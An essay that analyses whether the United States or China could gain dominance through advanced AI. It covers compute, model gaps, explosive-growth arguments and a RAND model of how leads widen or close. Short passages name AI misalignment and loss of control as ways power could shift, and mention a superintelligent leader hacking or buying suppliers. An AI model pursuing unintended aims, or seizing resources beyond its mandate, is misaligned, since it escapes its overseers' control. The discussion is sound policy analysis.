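# Preventing either US or Chinese dominance in advanced AI: the economic and security tradeoffs

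## What dominance in AI means and where the two countries stand

The United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and each government worries about what the other could do with a large lead. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal calls the AI world bipolar. Some people want the United States to win outright, some want neither country to dominate, and some want to postpone the most powerful systems altogether. Beijing objects to being held back. Preventing dominance by holding back the leader can mean giving up economic growth, and doing so by force can mean war.

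A state is dominant when it can get its way against another state that cannot effectively resist. Balance is a distribution of power in which neither country is dominant, even if one is stronger. The Soviet economy was smaller than the American one throughout the Cold War, yet neither country could dictate to the other. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme case a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. Dominance requires less, since a state could force a rival to give up a disputed territory with far less power than it would need to rule the world.

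Much of the argument concerns systems more capable than today's. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work that people do, and superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Definitions of AGI vary. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, notes that some rest on economic effects, such as $100 billion in profits or 10% world growth. Participants in a discussion summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) preferred to consider whether a system can automate a large part of research and development, work on its own for long periods, or shape military outcomes. That seems the better test for questions of power, since a country gains from what its AI does.

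Compute, an intelligence explosion and diffusion can all affect the size of a lead. Compute is the computing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI. An intelligence explosion is fast, self-reinforcing progress that begins when AI does the research that improves AI, and it could turn a small lead into a big one. Diffusion is the spread of a technology to other firms and countries by trade, imitation, publication or theft, and it can shrink a lead. One current example is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, of distilling from the American company Anthropic.

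### Better models, a larger economy and the power to coerce

Talk of "winning" AI often conflates leading in models, having the larger economy and being able to coerce the other country. A country leads in models when its developers have the most capable systems. The research group Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier between 2023 and the end of 2025 came from the United States. Economic size depends on factories, workers and power stations as well as software. The American economy is larger at market exchange rates, but China's is larger after adjusting for local prices. Coercion is harder to achieve than either kind of lead. Years of better models have not let the United States coerce China, because China has nuclear weapons, a large military and an economy on which many other countries depend.

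An economic lead in AI could in theory become permanent. RAND, an American research organisation, asks when an early lead in AGI would bring lasting economic dominance and when it would bring only temporary gains. It calls the lasting case decisive economic advantage, in which economic feedback keeps widening the lead until the follower cannot restore the balance. The more ordinary first-mover advantage is an early, temporary lead in AI capability, use or infrastructure.

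In his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that superintelligence would merge all of this into one. It would amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers that could, if they worked on weapons, make a century of military progress in less than a decade. Robot factories could then mass-produce the drones and missile interceptors they designed. A lead of one to three years in AI could therefore equal a lead of decades in arms. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with better sensors, aircraft and guided weapons beat Iraq, which had the world's fourth-largest army, in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000. He thinks a lead of only months might be enough if the intelligence explosion is fast.

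Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner responds that better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones would sabotage them, and mass-produced interceptors would stop any remaining missiles. That plan has to work almost perfectly the first time, against a country that may have anticipated it. He grants that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction will slow things down. His argument is also about all-out war. Most conflicts are smaller, and the side with better technology sometimes withdraws, as the United States did from Afghanistan.

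### How a lead would have to become power

*Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists. Its main conclusion is that building AGI would not automatically make either country dominant. The state would have to apply it to specific valuable tasks, at a cost competitive with other methods, and could sometimes fail to turn the capability into power.

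CNAS names five mechanisms through which AGI could shift power between the two countries:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity;
- influence over the global information environment;
- new military capabilities;
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control;
- downstream political effects.

Aschenbrenner has in mind dominance through growth and weapons. A less familiar route is influence over information. If much of the world gets its answers from one country's AI systems, that country or its companies can shape what people read and believe. Segal describes a more direct form of pressure, in which AI companies cut weaker states off from data, compute or models during a dispute over tax or content rules.

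The last two mechanisms can hurt the country that is ahead, and could leave it weaker even if it reaches AGI first. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend, and the first country to hand important work to very powerful systems runs that risk first. The political effects include what AGI does to society at home, and CNAS wants Washington to reduce the harm before it weakens social cohesion.

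Private companies hold much of the American lead in AI. Five of them, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of data and reports. The US government spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, by Segal's figures, while American private investment exceeded $109 billion in 2024. The government cannot assume that AI companies will cooperate. The Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons and labelled it a supply chain risk, even as the US military was using the company's Claude model in operations in Iran. The interests of Chinese companies and the state sometimes diverge too, but Segal has little doubt that the Communist Party is in command, and he counts the stability of the relationship between companies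 and the state among China's advantages.

CNAS warns that the arrival of AGI may be neither a discrete event nor an observable one, which would leave each government acting on guesses about whether the other had reached it. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a set of expert papers, examines whether this ambiguous period before AGI is more dangerous than the race itself.

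### The two countries in December 2026

The model scores in the table come from an index by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, as reported by 祁 (2026) in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American large models ahead again?"). Epoch AI estimated the compute shares from customs records and data on domestic production. The investment figures are from Stanford University's yearly AI Index, as reported in The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). The rough electricity comparison is from Aschenbrenner. The robot counts are from the International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, partly from its *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026) and *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026).

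| Measure | United States | China | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, Artificial Analysis index | 65 (Claude Fable 5.2) | 47 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | December 2026 | 祁 |
| Share of AI compute acquired since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | October 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Private AI investment | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | AI Index of April 2026 | The Next Web |
| Electricity capacity | roughly flat | added about as much as the whole US capacity | decade to 2024 | Situational Awareness |
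| Manufacturing: factory robots in use | fewer than Japan's 450,000 or so | about 2 million | published May 2026 | International Federation of Robotics |
| Industrial robots installed in a year | 38,000 | 295,000 | US 2025, China 2024 | International Federation of Robotics; International Federation of Robotics |

The gap between models is the hardest of these to interpret. In April 2026, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) said the gap between the top American and Chinese models had almost completely closed, and The Next Web put it at 2.7%. The same month, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier. Both findings can be right, because when the leading models all score near the top of a test, a difference of a few points can represent many months of progress.

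On 17 July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) placed Kimi K3 within three points of Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's strongest model on its index. On 9 October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. At the end of October, Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index around real software engineering, scientific research, harder reasoning and more unpublished questions. A Kimi model that had ranked fourth in the world under the old version fell sharply under the new one, so the 18-point gap in the table is not comparable with July's three-point gap. 祁, who runs an AI business, nevertheless thinks the new test exposes a weakness that the old ones missed.

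Estimates of the lag in months have changed less. Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14. The Decoder reported in 2026 that the UK's AI Security Institute put openly released models four to seven months behind. The headline of *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), from late November, gives a lag of up to nine months. Months are probably the better unit for judging dominance, because they show how long a leader could act before the follower had something similar. A seven-month lead matters little if progress is slow, but it might matter enormously in an intelligence explosion.

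An average can also hide gaps in the skills most relevant to coercion. Kimi K3 did much worse than the leading American models at exploiting software flaws, though CAISI's estimate of its overall cyber ability rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks and has a wide margin of error.

The United States has a very large lead in compute. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Chinese totals are uncertain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own figures for China, which run to July 2025, as lower bounds, because they cover only verified systems in a country that discloses little. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s had entered China illicitly by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's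 compute, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought China could get ample compute from its own, less advanced chips. So far he seems to have been too optimistic about Chinese production, as Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, partly because of American export controls.

The American position also has a weak point. According to Stanford HAI, the United States hosts 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, but one company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. TSMC is based in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory.

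The investment figures leave out government money, so they understate Chinese spending by an unknown amount. But the gap in revenue is similar. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms earned about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earned from AI.

China's strength is manufacturing. It installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, and the International Federation of Robotics estimates that it installed about ten times as many as the United States in 2025. Its five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 puts robots at the centre of industry and directs AI research towards physical uses. Factory robots don't necessarily use AI, so these counts measure industrial capacity more than AI. Industrial capacity still matters because much of what AGI might design, including weapons, would have to be built. The United States leads in chips and models while China leads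 in manufacturing and electricity, so the two are balanced in that neither can dictate to the other, even though one is far ahead on some measures.

### Four aims in dispute

Aschenbrenner makes the fullest case that the United States should win. He most fears a dictator with superintelligence, who could watch every citizen and command robot police that never rebel, removing the things that ended past dictatorships. He also argues that a large lead makes development safer. A country two years ahead could stop for six months when its systems start behaving strangely and still be ahead, unlike a country with a two-month lead. Official US policy takes the same position with less theory. President Trump says that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to ABC News' *China and the US are competing for AI dominance* (2026), and he has played down calls from American technology leaders to slow development.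 The weakness in the safety argument is that it depends on the leading country using its lead to be cautious, and a government that believes winning is everything has a reason not to.

Beijing argues that China should not be contained, and accuses the United States of pursuing an AI monopoly by restricting access to advanced chips. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged Washington in September 2026 to keep looking for ways to limit Chinese AI, China's Foreign Ministry called it "fearmongering" and said that all parties should work together. Beijing fears permanent dependence on a rival that can cut off its supply. Its strongest argument is about fairness. AI may come to matter for medicine, science and wages everywhere, and no country has an obvious right to decide how much of it another may have. Beijing's position fits with CNAS's finding that AGI is rising among its priorities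 but does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley's. Americans reply that China's policy of military-civil fusion moves such technology quickly to its armed forces, so a chip sold for a hospital may end up in military use.

**Neither should dominate.** This view has less official backing. Segal describes middle powers, including the European Union, India, Japan and South Korea, that want to depend less on Washington and Beijing and hope for a world with several centres of AI. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the race itself, and traces how a general worry about misuse of AI turned, around 2021 and 2022, into a worry about China getting to AGI first and gaining "unspecified advantages". People who hold this view mainly fear power that nobody can check, whichever country has it. They also fear what a desperate rival might do to prevent it, including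 preventive war, an attack made now because the attacker expects to be much weaker later. Aschenbrenner's own reasoning partly supports this view. He says he trusts democracy because he does not know which values are right, and so relies on competition and the correction of errors. A world with one unchallengeable state, even a democratic one, would have less of both. But a balance also leaves two governments with very dangerous technology and strong reasons to hurry.

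**Nobody should build superintelligence yet.** In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, signed it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They fear human extinction, and if they are right, it doesn't matter which country builds superintelligence first, because neither could control it. Aschenbrenner objects that a treaty would be too easy to break, because any government that takes superintelligence seriously enough to sign will also see how much it could gain by racing ahead in secret. Wanting a slowdown also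 doesn't settle what to do about China, since Amodei's September essay called for both an AI slowdown and continued limits on Chinese AI.

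## How a lead in AI could make one economy outgrow all others

A country might become dominant without attacking anyone, by growing until every other economy is tiny beside its own. Tom Davidson tentatively explores this possibility in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies how advanced AI could change the world. He sees growth as a way to gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage without breaking international norms. He sets aside whether other countries would go to war to stop it.

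### Why accelerating growth favours the larger economy

In recent history most economies have grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. When two countries grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative sizes stay fixed. If American output is eight times Britain's and both grow at 2% a year, it will still be eight times Britain's in a century.

Davidson expects this pattern to break once AGI and capable robots can together do both cognitive and physical work. Today a country can build more factories, but it can't quickly produce more workers. With AI and robots, it could spend its output on more labour, which would produce more output to pay for still more labour. The growth rate would then rise over time, which economists call superexponential growth.

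Growth in world output has accelerated before, taking thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year and then only a few hundred to reach 3% (Davidson 2021, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*). Davidson attributes this to a feedback loop in which new ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when families in the richest countries began having fewer children as they got richer, and income per person in those countries has since grown at about 2% a year. AI systems could restore the loop by producing ideas in place of the missing people. The long-run data are an unreliable guide, though. A curve that fits them well implies infinite world output by 2047, and Davidson himself calls explosive growth this century plausible but far from certain.

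A toy model shows what accelerating growth does to a lead. It is only an illustration, with round numbers. Let *Y* be a country's output and *t* the time in years:

dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

Dividing both sides by *Y* gives the growth rate, aY^b. If *b* is zero, the economy grows at rate *a* whatever its size, which is ordinary exponential growth. If *b* is above zero, larger economies grow faster. With b = 1 and a = 0.02, an economy of size 1 starts out growing 2% a year and one of size 1.5 starts out growing 3%. Output then follows the curve Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − aY₀t), where Y₀ is the starting size. Davidson uses the same type of curve in his charts.

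| Year | Larger economy (growth rate) | Smaller economy (growth rate) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 (3%) | 1.0 (2%) | 1.5 |
| 20 | 3.75 (7.5%) | 1.67 (3.3%) | 2.25 |
| 25 | 6 (12%) | 2 (4%) | 3 |
| 30 | 15 (30%) | 2.5 (5%) | 6 |
| 32 | 37.5 (75%) | 2.8 (5.6%) | 13.5 |

The smaller economy follows the same path as the larger one, always about 17 years behind. The ratio of their sizes rises because the larger economy grows so much more in those 17 years than it used to. Davidson gives a similar example. A country that is 50% larger than its rival is about 14 years ahead at today's growth of 3%. If output later doubles every two years, a 14-year lead is seven doublings, which makes the leader 128 times as large as its rival.

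A seven-month delay would produce a 128-fold gap only if output doubled every month. In Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth*, Damon Binder estimates that an economy with free labour would double roughly once a year. At that pace, a seven-month delay would make the leader only about 1.5 times as large. China could also be months behind in AI models but lose less time in industry, because it already has the factories.

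The toy model cannot hold for ever, because the larger economy's output becomes infinite after 33 years and four months, and the smaller one's after 50 years. Real machines take time to build other machines, and they need land, energy and materials. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that progress in AI research can't approach infinity at a fixed date unless the time each feedback cycle takes shrinks rapidly towards zero, though growth can still be faster than exponential. Davidson's argument only needs growth to accelerate until output doubles every couple of years. He thinks that at the limits of technology it could double in weeks.

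### Half of world output and the need for foreign chips

Losing trade is a problem for a country that wants to grow alone. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading while other countries kept trading with each other, they would form a bloc three times its size and would outgrow it. So to outgrow the rest of the world without trading with it, a country or group of countries needs to start with more than half of world output.

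No country produces more than half of the world's output. Davidson thinks AI could enable one to, and points to Britain, whose share rose from about 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. American output is now about a third of the rest of the world's. If it grew eightfold relative to the rest, the United States would have 72% of the total, and a similar rise would give China two-thirds. Britain's rise shows that new technology can multiply a country's share, but it is weak evidence that a share could pass half, since it took four centuries and stopped at 8%. By 1900 the American economy, which had adopted much of the same technology, was larger than the British one.

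A bloc might outgrow the rest of the world sooner than a single country could. Davidson's figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to just over 50%, so together they could in theory outgrow everyone else without first increasing their share. But losing Canada alone would end that majority, and the European Union and Japan are among the middle powers that want to depend less on Washington.

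Members of a bloc would also have to worry about being excluded next. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them trade only with each other and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. He replies that a common ideology such as democracy could hold a bloc together, and that a national government could stop part of its own economy from splitting off. The second reply seems stronger, because allies that had helped one country to dominate would have little left to bargain with if it later decided to exclude them.

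Even a country with most of the world's output would depend on others for essential goods. The chip industry spans many countries, and the United States would have to rediscover everything the Dutch company ASML knows about chipmaking machines before it could produce advanced chips alone. Davidson accepts that suddenly ending trade would do economic damage. But if it cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, the leader would still have more than half of what was left and would start to pull away. The leader could use the threat of ending trade to negotiate terms that protected its lead, or it could withdraw from trade gradually. If output was going to double every year or faster, he argues, a short setback might seem worth accepting to gain dominance.

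His example assumes everyone suffers equally. But an AI leader cut off from foreign chipmaking would lose the input its growth depended on, while a rival with more factories and less need for the newest chips might lose far less.

### Could followers copy fast enough?

The objection that Davidson finds most convincing is that followers can copy technology that the leader has to discover. Japan and China both grew much faster than the United States for long periods in the 20th century by adopting methods that already existed. In AI, OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 with a graph showing that performance improved as the model used more compute to answer, and that graph alone made similar systems easier to build. Foreign companies can also learn from physical products, for example by buying a robot and taking it apart.

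Davidson expects AGI to give companies even more reason to trade. AI could supply enormous amounts of thinking, but most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States. In his example, German workers follow instructions from American AI systems to build advanced robots with the machines they already have. Several American AI companies compete for the business, so the German firms keep much of the profit. The robots are also in Germany, where they build the next generation.

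Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who led the writing of *AI 2027*, a scenario about an intelligence explosion, thinks rivals would copy the leader's technology far too slowly to catch up, because people spy, leak and take products apart at human speed. If China were making technical progress at 100 times the normal pace, American engineers might still need months or years to copy a new Chinese machine, and it would be obsolete by then. Secrets would also be easier to keep, because they would be held by AI systems in a data centre and a rival would have no employees to bribe. Kokotajlo thinks even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked or blockaded it.

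Davidson replied that the followers would have AI too. Someone who copies a product starts with clues, so AI should speed up copying at least as much as it speeds up invention. He also thinks spying and hacking account for only a small part of diffusion, and that selling and publishing matter more.

Davidson and Kokotajlo disagreed largely because Davidson had assumed that both sides would have similar AI, while Kokotajlo had assumed that only the leader would have superintelligence. Davidson then estimated that in an intelligence explosion as fast as the one in *AI 2027*, a six-month lead might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, who were also much smarter and thought four times as fast. He agreed that German companies with the weaker AI might then fail to keep up.

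They still disagreed about how far the build-up of factories and robots would get before other countries caught up in AI. Davidson expects the burst of software progress to run out and other countries to catch up while the build-up still has years to run. Kokotajlo expects the software burst and the build-up to overlap. He thinks that by the time other countries caught up, the leader would already have more than half of the world's physical capital, counted by how useful it is for further growth.

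A lot depends on how quickly factories and robots can multiply. Davidson considers a single company that has bought $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before its rivals catch up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. To overtake it, the company would have to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson initially expected capital to double about once a year just after AGI, which would leave the company with only about $1.7 trillion. He later thought faster doubling more plausible, because AI would be much more capable by the end of the software explosion. Existing companies could slow this growth by refusing to cooperate. ASML might hold out for a large share of the profits, or wait six months and deal with the company in second place instead. Kokotajlo answers that a superintelligent rival could buy ASML, hack it or pay its suppliers to switch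 sides.

Kokotajlo is probably right that a follower without comparable AI could not copy quickly enough. But his conclusion also depends on heavy industry multiplying faster than it ever has.

### What it would take to outgrow the world deliberately

Davidson concludes that the country leading in AI could outgrow all others, but, in Forethought's summary, "only if it was trying hard to do so". Its government would have to stop technology from spreading, even when the spread made the country richer. That would mean blocking many foreign sales of AI services, robots and other new products, defending much better against spies and hackers, and stopping foreign customers from distilling the country's models. These measures would lower the country's output in the short run but raise its share of world output later.

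In principle, the government could allow a sale whenever the buyer paid enough to cover the value of the knowledge that leaked with it. Davidson thinks that would take remarkable coordination. American companies compete with each other for foreign customers, and many Americans would object to making the whole world, including other democracies, poorer so that their country could dominate.

He sees two ways it might happen anyway. The more likely is that the United States and its allies extend their controls on AI chips into a wider effort to outgrow authoritarian countries. A Chinese-led bloc could attempt the same against its rivals if China took the lead in AI. The other is that a small group stages a coup and then uses obedient AI systems to run the government and the economy. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill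 also discuss whether authoritarian states might have an advantage in rapid industrial growth, and so could win the industrial race even after losing the race to AGI. China's lead in manufacturing makes that possibility worth taking seriously.

If Davidson is right, ordinary trade does a lot to prevent economic dominance and also makes the leader richer. Controls meant to keep a rival weak could instead help the country that imposes them become dominant.

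The leader might also claim resources that nobody owns yet, above all in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Davidson argues that these resources could make a temporary lead permanent. A country with 90% of world output would eventually reach the limits of technology, and the others would then catch up unless it had already taken 90% of the solar system's energy. He is unsure whether a country with, say, 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of what is in space. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids states from claiming territory there, so taking these resources would be harder to reconcile with international norms than growth at home.

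A country that outgrew all others would still have to turn its wealth into power. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can dominate neither because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson agreed that he should have addressed this. Like Aschenbrenner, he expects a large enough lead to eventually produce technology that could overcome a nuclear deterrent. That may be true for a country with nearly all of the world's output, but Russia's example suggests that a much smaller lead would not be enough.

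### The case that bottlenecks would prevent explosive growth

Most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much. American income per person has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive, because people still have to decide what to calculate.

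Economists call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) illustrates the idea with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because rubber seals failed in the cold. The shuttle depended on those seals, however good its other parts were. In an economy, the weak links might be land, natural resources or the time organisations need to adapt.

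Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, work out how much weak links matter. Suppose that AI became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share *s* of the economy's costs, while everything else stayed the same. Output would be multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so with σ at 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 2%. Jones and Tonetti then consider all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy. With σ at 0.3, their main assumption, infinite productivity in that third would raise output by only 18%. If the United States got all of that gain and other countries got none, its share of world output would rise from 25% to about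 28%.

The result is very sensitive to σ. If σ were 0.75, the same change would more than triple output. The calculation also assumes that people still do physical work, whereas Davidson assumes that robots do it. Growth also explodes in Jones and Tonetti's model if machines eventually take over every task. So the two sides largely agree that full automation would lead to explosive growth, but disagree about how long the last tasks would take to automate.

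Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures. If machines improve as they have across American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, output becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. In a toy model with an exponent of 2.06 and initial growth of 4.2%, output becomes infinite in about 23 years. The full model takes about 40 years, which suggests that weak links (essential tasks that are slow to improve) delay the explosion but don't prevent it.

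If machines could never do some tasks, total output would probably not grow explosively. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may be needed for decades to run kindergartens, rewire old buildings and look after patients with dementia. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes a similar point about checking AI's work: even if machines did 99% of a job, the 1% that needed human oversight could delay the whole job. This is a weaker argument against dominance, because a country could multiply its robots, power stations and weapons even if childcare remained scarce.

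AI research could have its own bottlenecks. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes how progress could slow if AI agents lacked the judgement to choose good research questions, or if developers ran short of compute for experiments and training. Trammell and Korinek reviewed economic models of full automation and found that automating research alone might not transform growth, whereas automating all production would raise it dramatically.

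Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, are more optimistic about research. In their model, better technology in one field speeds up research in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these effects together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of work in other sectors was enough to produce explosive growth within six years. Bottlenecks did not change the result as long as automation advanced quickly enough. Jones and Tonetti doubt that it will. A century and a half of steady growth supports their view, although none of the earlier technologies could do most of the work of the people who invented them.

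Jones also warns that someone with AI that was superhuman at software could do great harm by breaking a single weak link in the economy, such as the financial system. A country might therefore gain new ways to coerce a rival long before its own economy had outgrown the rest of the world.

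## A model of when an AI lead widens and when it closes

Technological leads have usually faded. Britain once monopolized industrial machinery and the United States once dominated semiconductors, but both lost ground as others copied them. Davidson's argument that one country could outgrow the rest depends on AGI breaking this pattern. Tobias Sytsma's RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) models when that could happen, using equations in which some forces widen a lead and others close it.

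Under Sytsma's definition, a lead is a decisive economic advantage only if, barring a large outside shock, no policy feasible for the follower could restore the balance in time to matter. A government might have this capacity for dominance without using it. In the simpler mathematical test, a lead is decisive if the gap grows by itself once the head start is over, and temporary if the gap shrinks.

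### Four gaps and three equations

The model has a leader and a follower, which can be countries or blocs. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level minus that of the follower's. A gap of 0 means the two are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much.

- The technology gap, Δx, is the difference in how productive each side's methods and AI systems make a unit of labour.
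- The deployment gap, Δz, is the difference in how much AI labour each side has put to work alongside its people.
- The hardware gap, Δh, is the difference in the chips, data centres and energy available to run AI.
- The income gap, Δy, is the difference in output per person, which follows from the other gaps and from ordinary capital such as buildings and machines.

These gaps can widen or close separately. In a shorter essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that appeared to match the best American ones in January 2025 at a fraction of the cost. Its efficiency narrowed the technology gap but didn't give China more data centres or increase the use of AI in Chinese companies.

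Three equations give the speed at which the first three gaps change:

dΔx/dt = φ + λ_x Δx + β min(Δz, Δh)

dΔz/dt = ξ + ρ Δx + λ_z Δz − τ max(Δz − Δh, 0)

dΔh/dt = ψ + μ Δy + λ_h Δh

| Symbol | What it does | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | Give the leader a temporary advantage in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 each |
| λ_x | Closes the technology gap through copying if negative; widens it if positive, because better AI speeds up the leader's research | −0.30 to 0.50 |
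| λ_z | Closes the deployment gap as the follower adopts AI and the leader's market fills up | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λ_h | Closes the hardware gap as the follower builds its own | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | Turns experience of using AI into better technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | Turns better technology into wider use | 0 to 1 |
| τ | Holds back deployment when the leader lacks the hardware for it | 0.1 to 0.9 |
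| μ | Turns extra income into extra hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

A λ of −0.14 means that a gap left alone would halve in about five years. The term min(Δz, Δh) in the first equation means that the leader learns only from the AI it runs, not from any additional AI it wants to deploy but lacks the chips to support.

The income gap depends on how quickly investment responds. If companies and banks quickly invest in whatever the new technology makes profitable, the gap is Δx + Δz when hardware is plentiful and Δx + Δh when it is scarce. If they respond slowly, the gap is smaller at first because ordinary capital takes time to build up. Sytsma also lets one unit of AI labour do between one and 16 times as much as a person. At the upper end, AI works all 168 hours of the week, about four times a normal working week, and is four times as efficient as a person.

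Only some of the ranges rest on evidence. Sytsma took the lower end of λ_x from studies of how fast research becomes obsolete, about 15% a year. The range for λ_z comes from smartphone adoption, which took four years to go from 10% to 50% of users, and the range for λ_h comes from how many years it takes to build chip factories and data centres. The highest μ represents spending 10% of national output on AI infrastructure every year, as if in a major war. Nobody has measured anything like β or ρ for AGI, so Sytsma let both range from no effect to a dominant one.

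### Three ways for a lead to keep growing

An intelligence explosion is the most direct way for a lead to widen. In this model it means that λ_x is positive, so a larger technology gap makes the gap grow faster. Sytsma's first condition for divergence is that λ_x outweighs λ_z, but in practice any positive λ_x is enough, because nothing else in the technology equation narrows the gap.

A lead can also grow when λ_x is negative and copying works. In what Sytsma calls the development flywheel, better AI leads to wider use, and wider use provides the data and experience to make better AI. With plentiful hardware, this loop wins if

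β × ρ > λ_x × λ_z

The left side is the strength of the loop, and the right side is the strength of copying and catching up. Both λs are negative here, so their product is positive.

With scarce hardware, better technology can't lead directly to wider use. It has to raise income first, which pays for more chips and data centres. If investment responds quickly, the gap grows when

β × μ > λ_x × (λ_h + μ)

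Sytsma calls this a hardware moat, because the shortage that slows the leader slows a poorer follower more.

A case that Sytsma calls the "stable gap" shows how much depends on hardware. All three λs are −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. Suppose hardware is plentiful and the technology gap is held at 1. The deployment gap will settle at about 2.7, where the push from better technology, 0.4, equals the pull of catching up, 0.15 × Δz. That produces enough learning to support a technology gap of 0.2 × 2.7 / 0.15, or about 3.6. This is more than 1, so the lead widens. The formula gives the same answer, since 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 exceeds 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225.

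If hardware is scarce, a technology gap of 1 raises income enough to support a hardware gap of only 0.5, which in turn supports a technology gap of only 0.67, so the lead closes. In the formula, 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 is less than −0.15 × (−0.15 + 0.05) = 0.015.

In the "development flywheel" case, the λs are −0.2, so copying is faster, but β and ρ are both 0.9 and μ is 0.1. The lead widens whether or not hardware is scarce. The table shows the results for this case and Sytsma's others.

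| Case | Plentiful hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall (AI stops improving much with size) | 0.005 < 0.0625, closes | 0.0005 < 0.06, closes |
| Stable gap | 0.08 > 0.0225, widens | 0.01 < 0.015, closes |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 > 0.04, widens | 0.09 > 0.02, widens |
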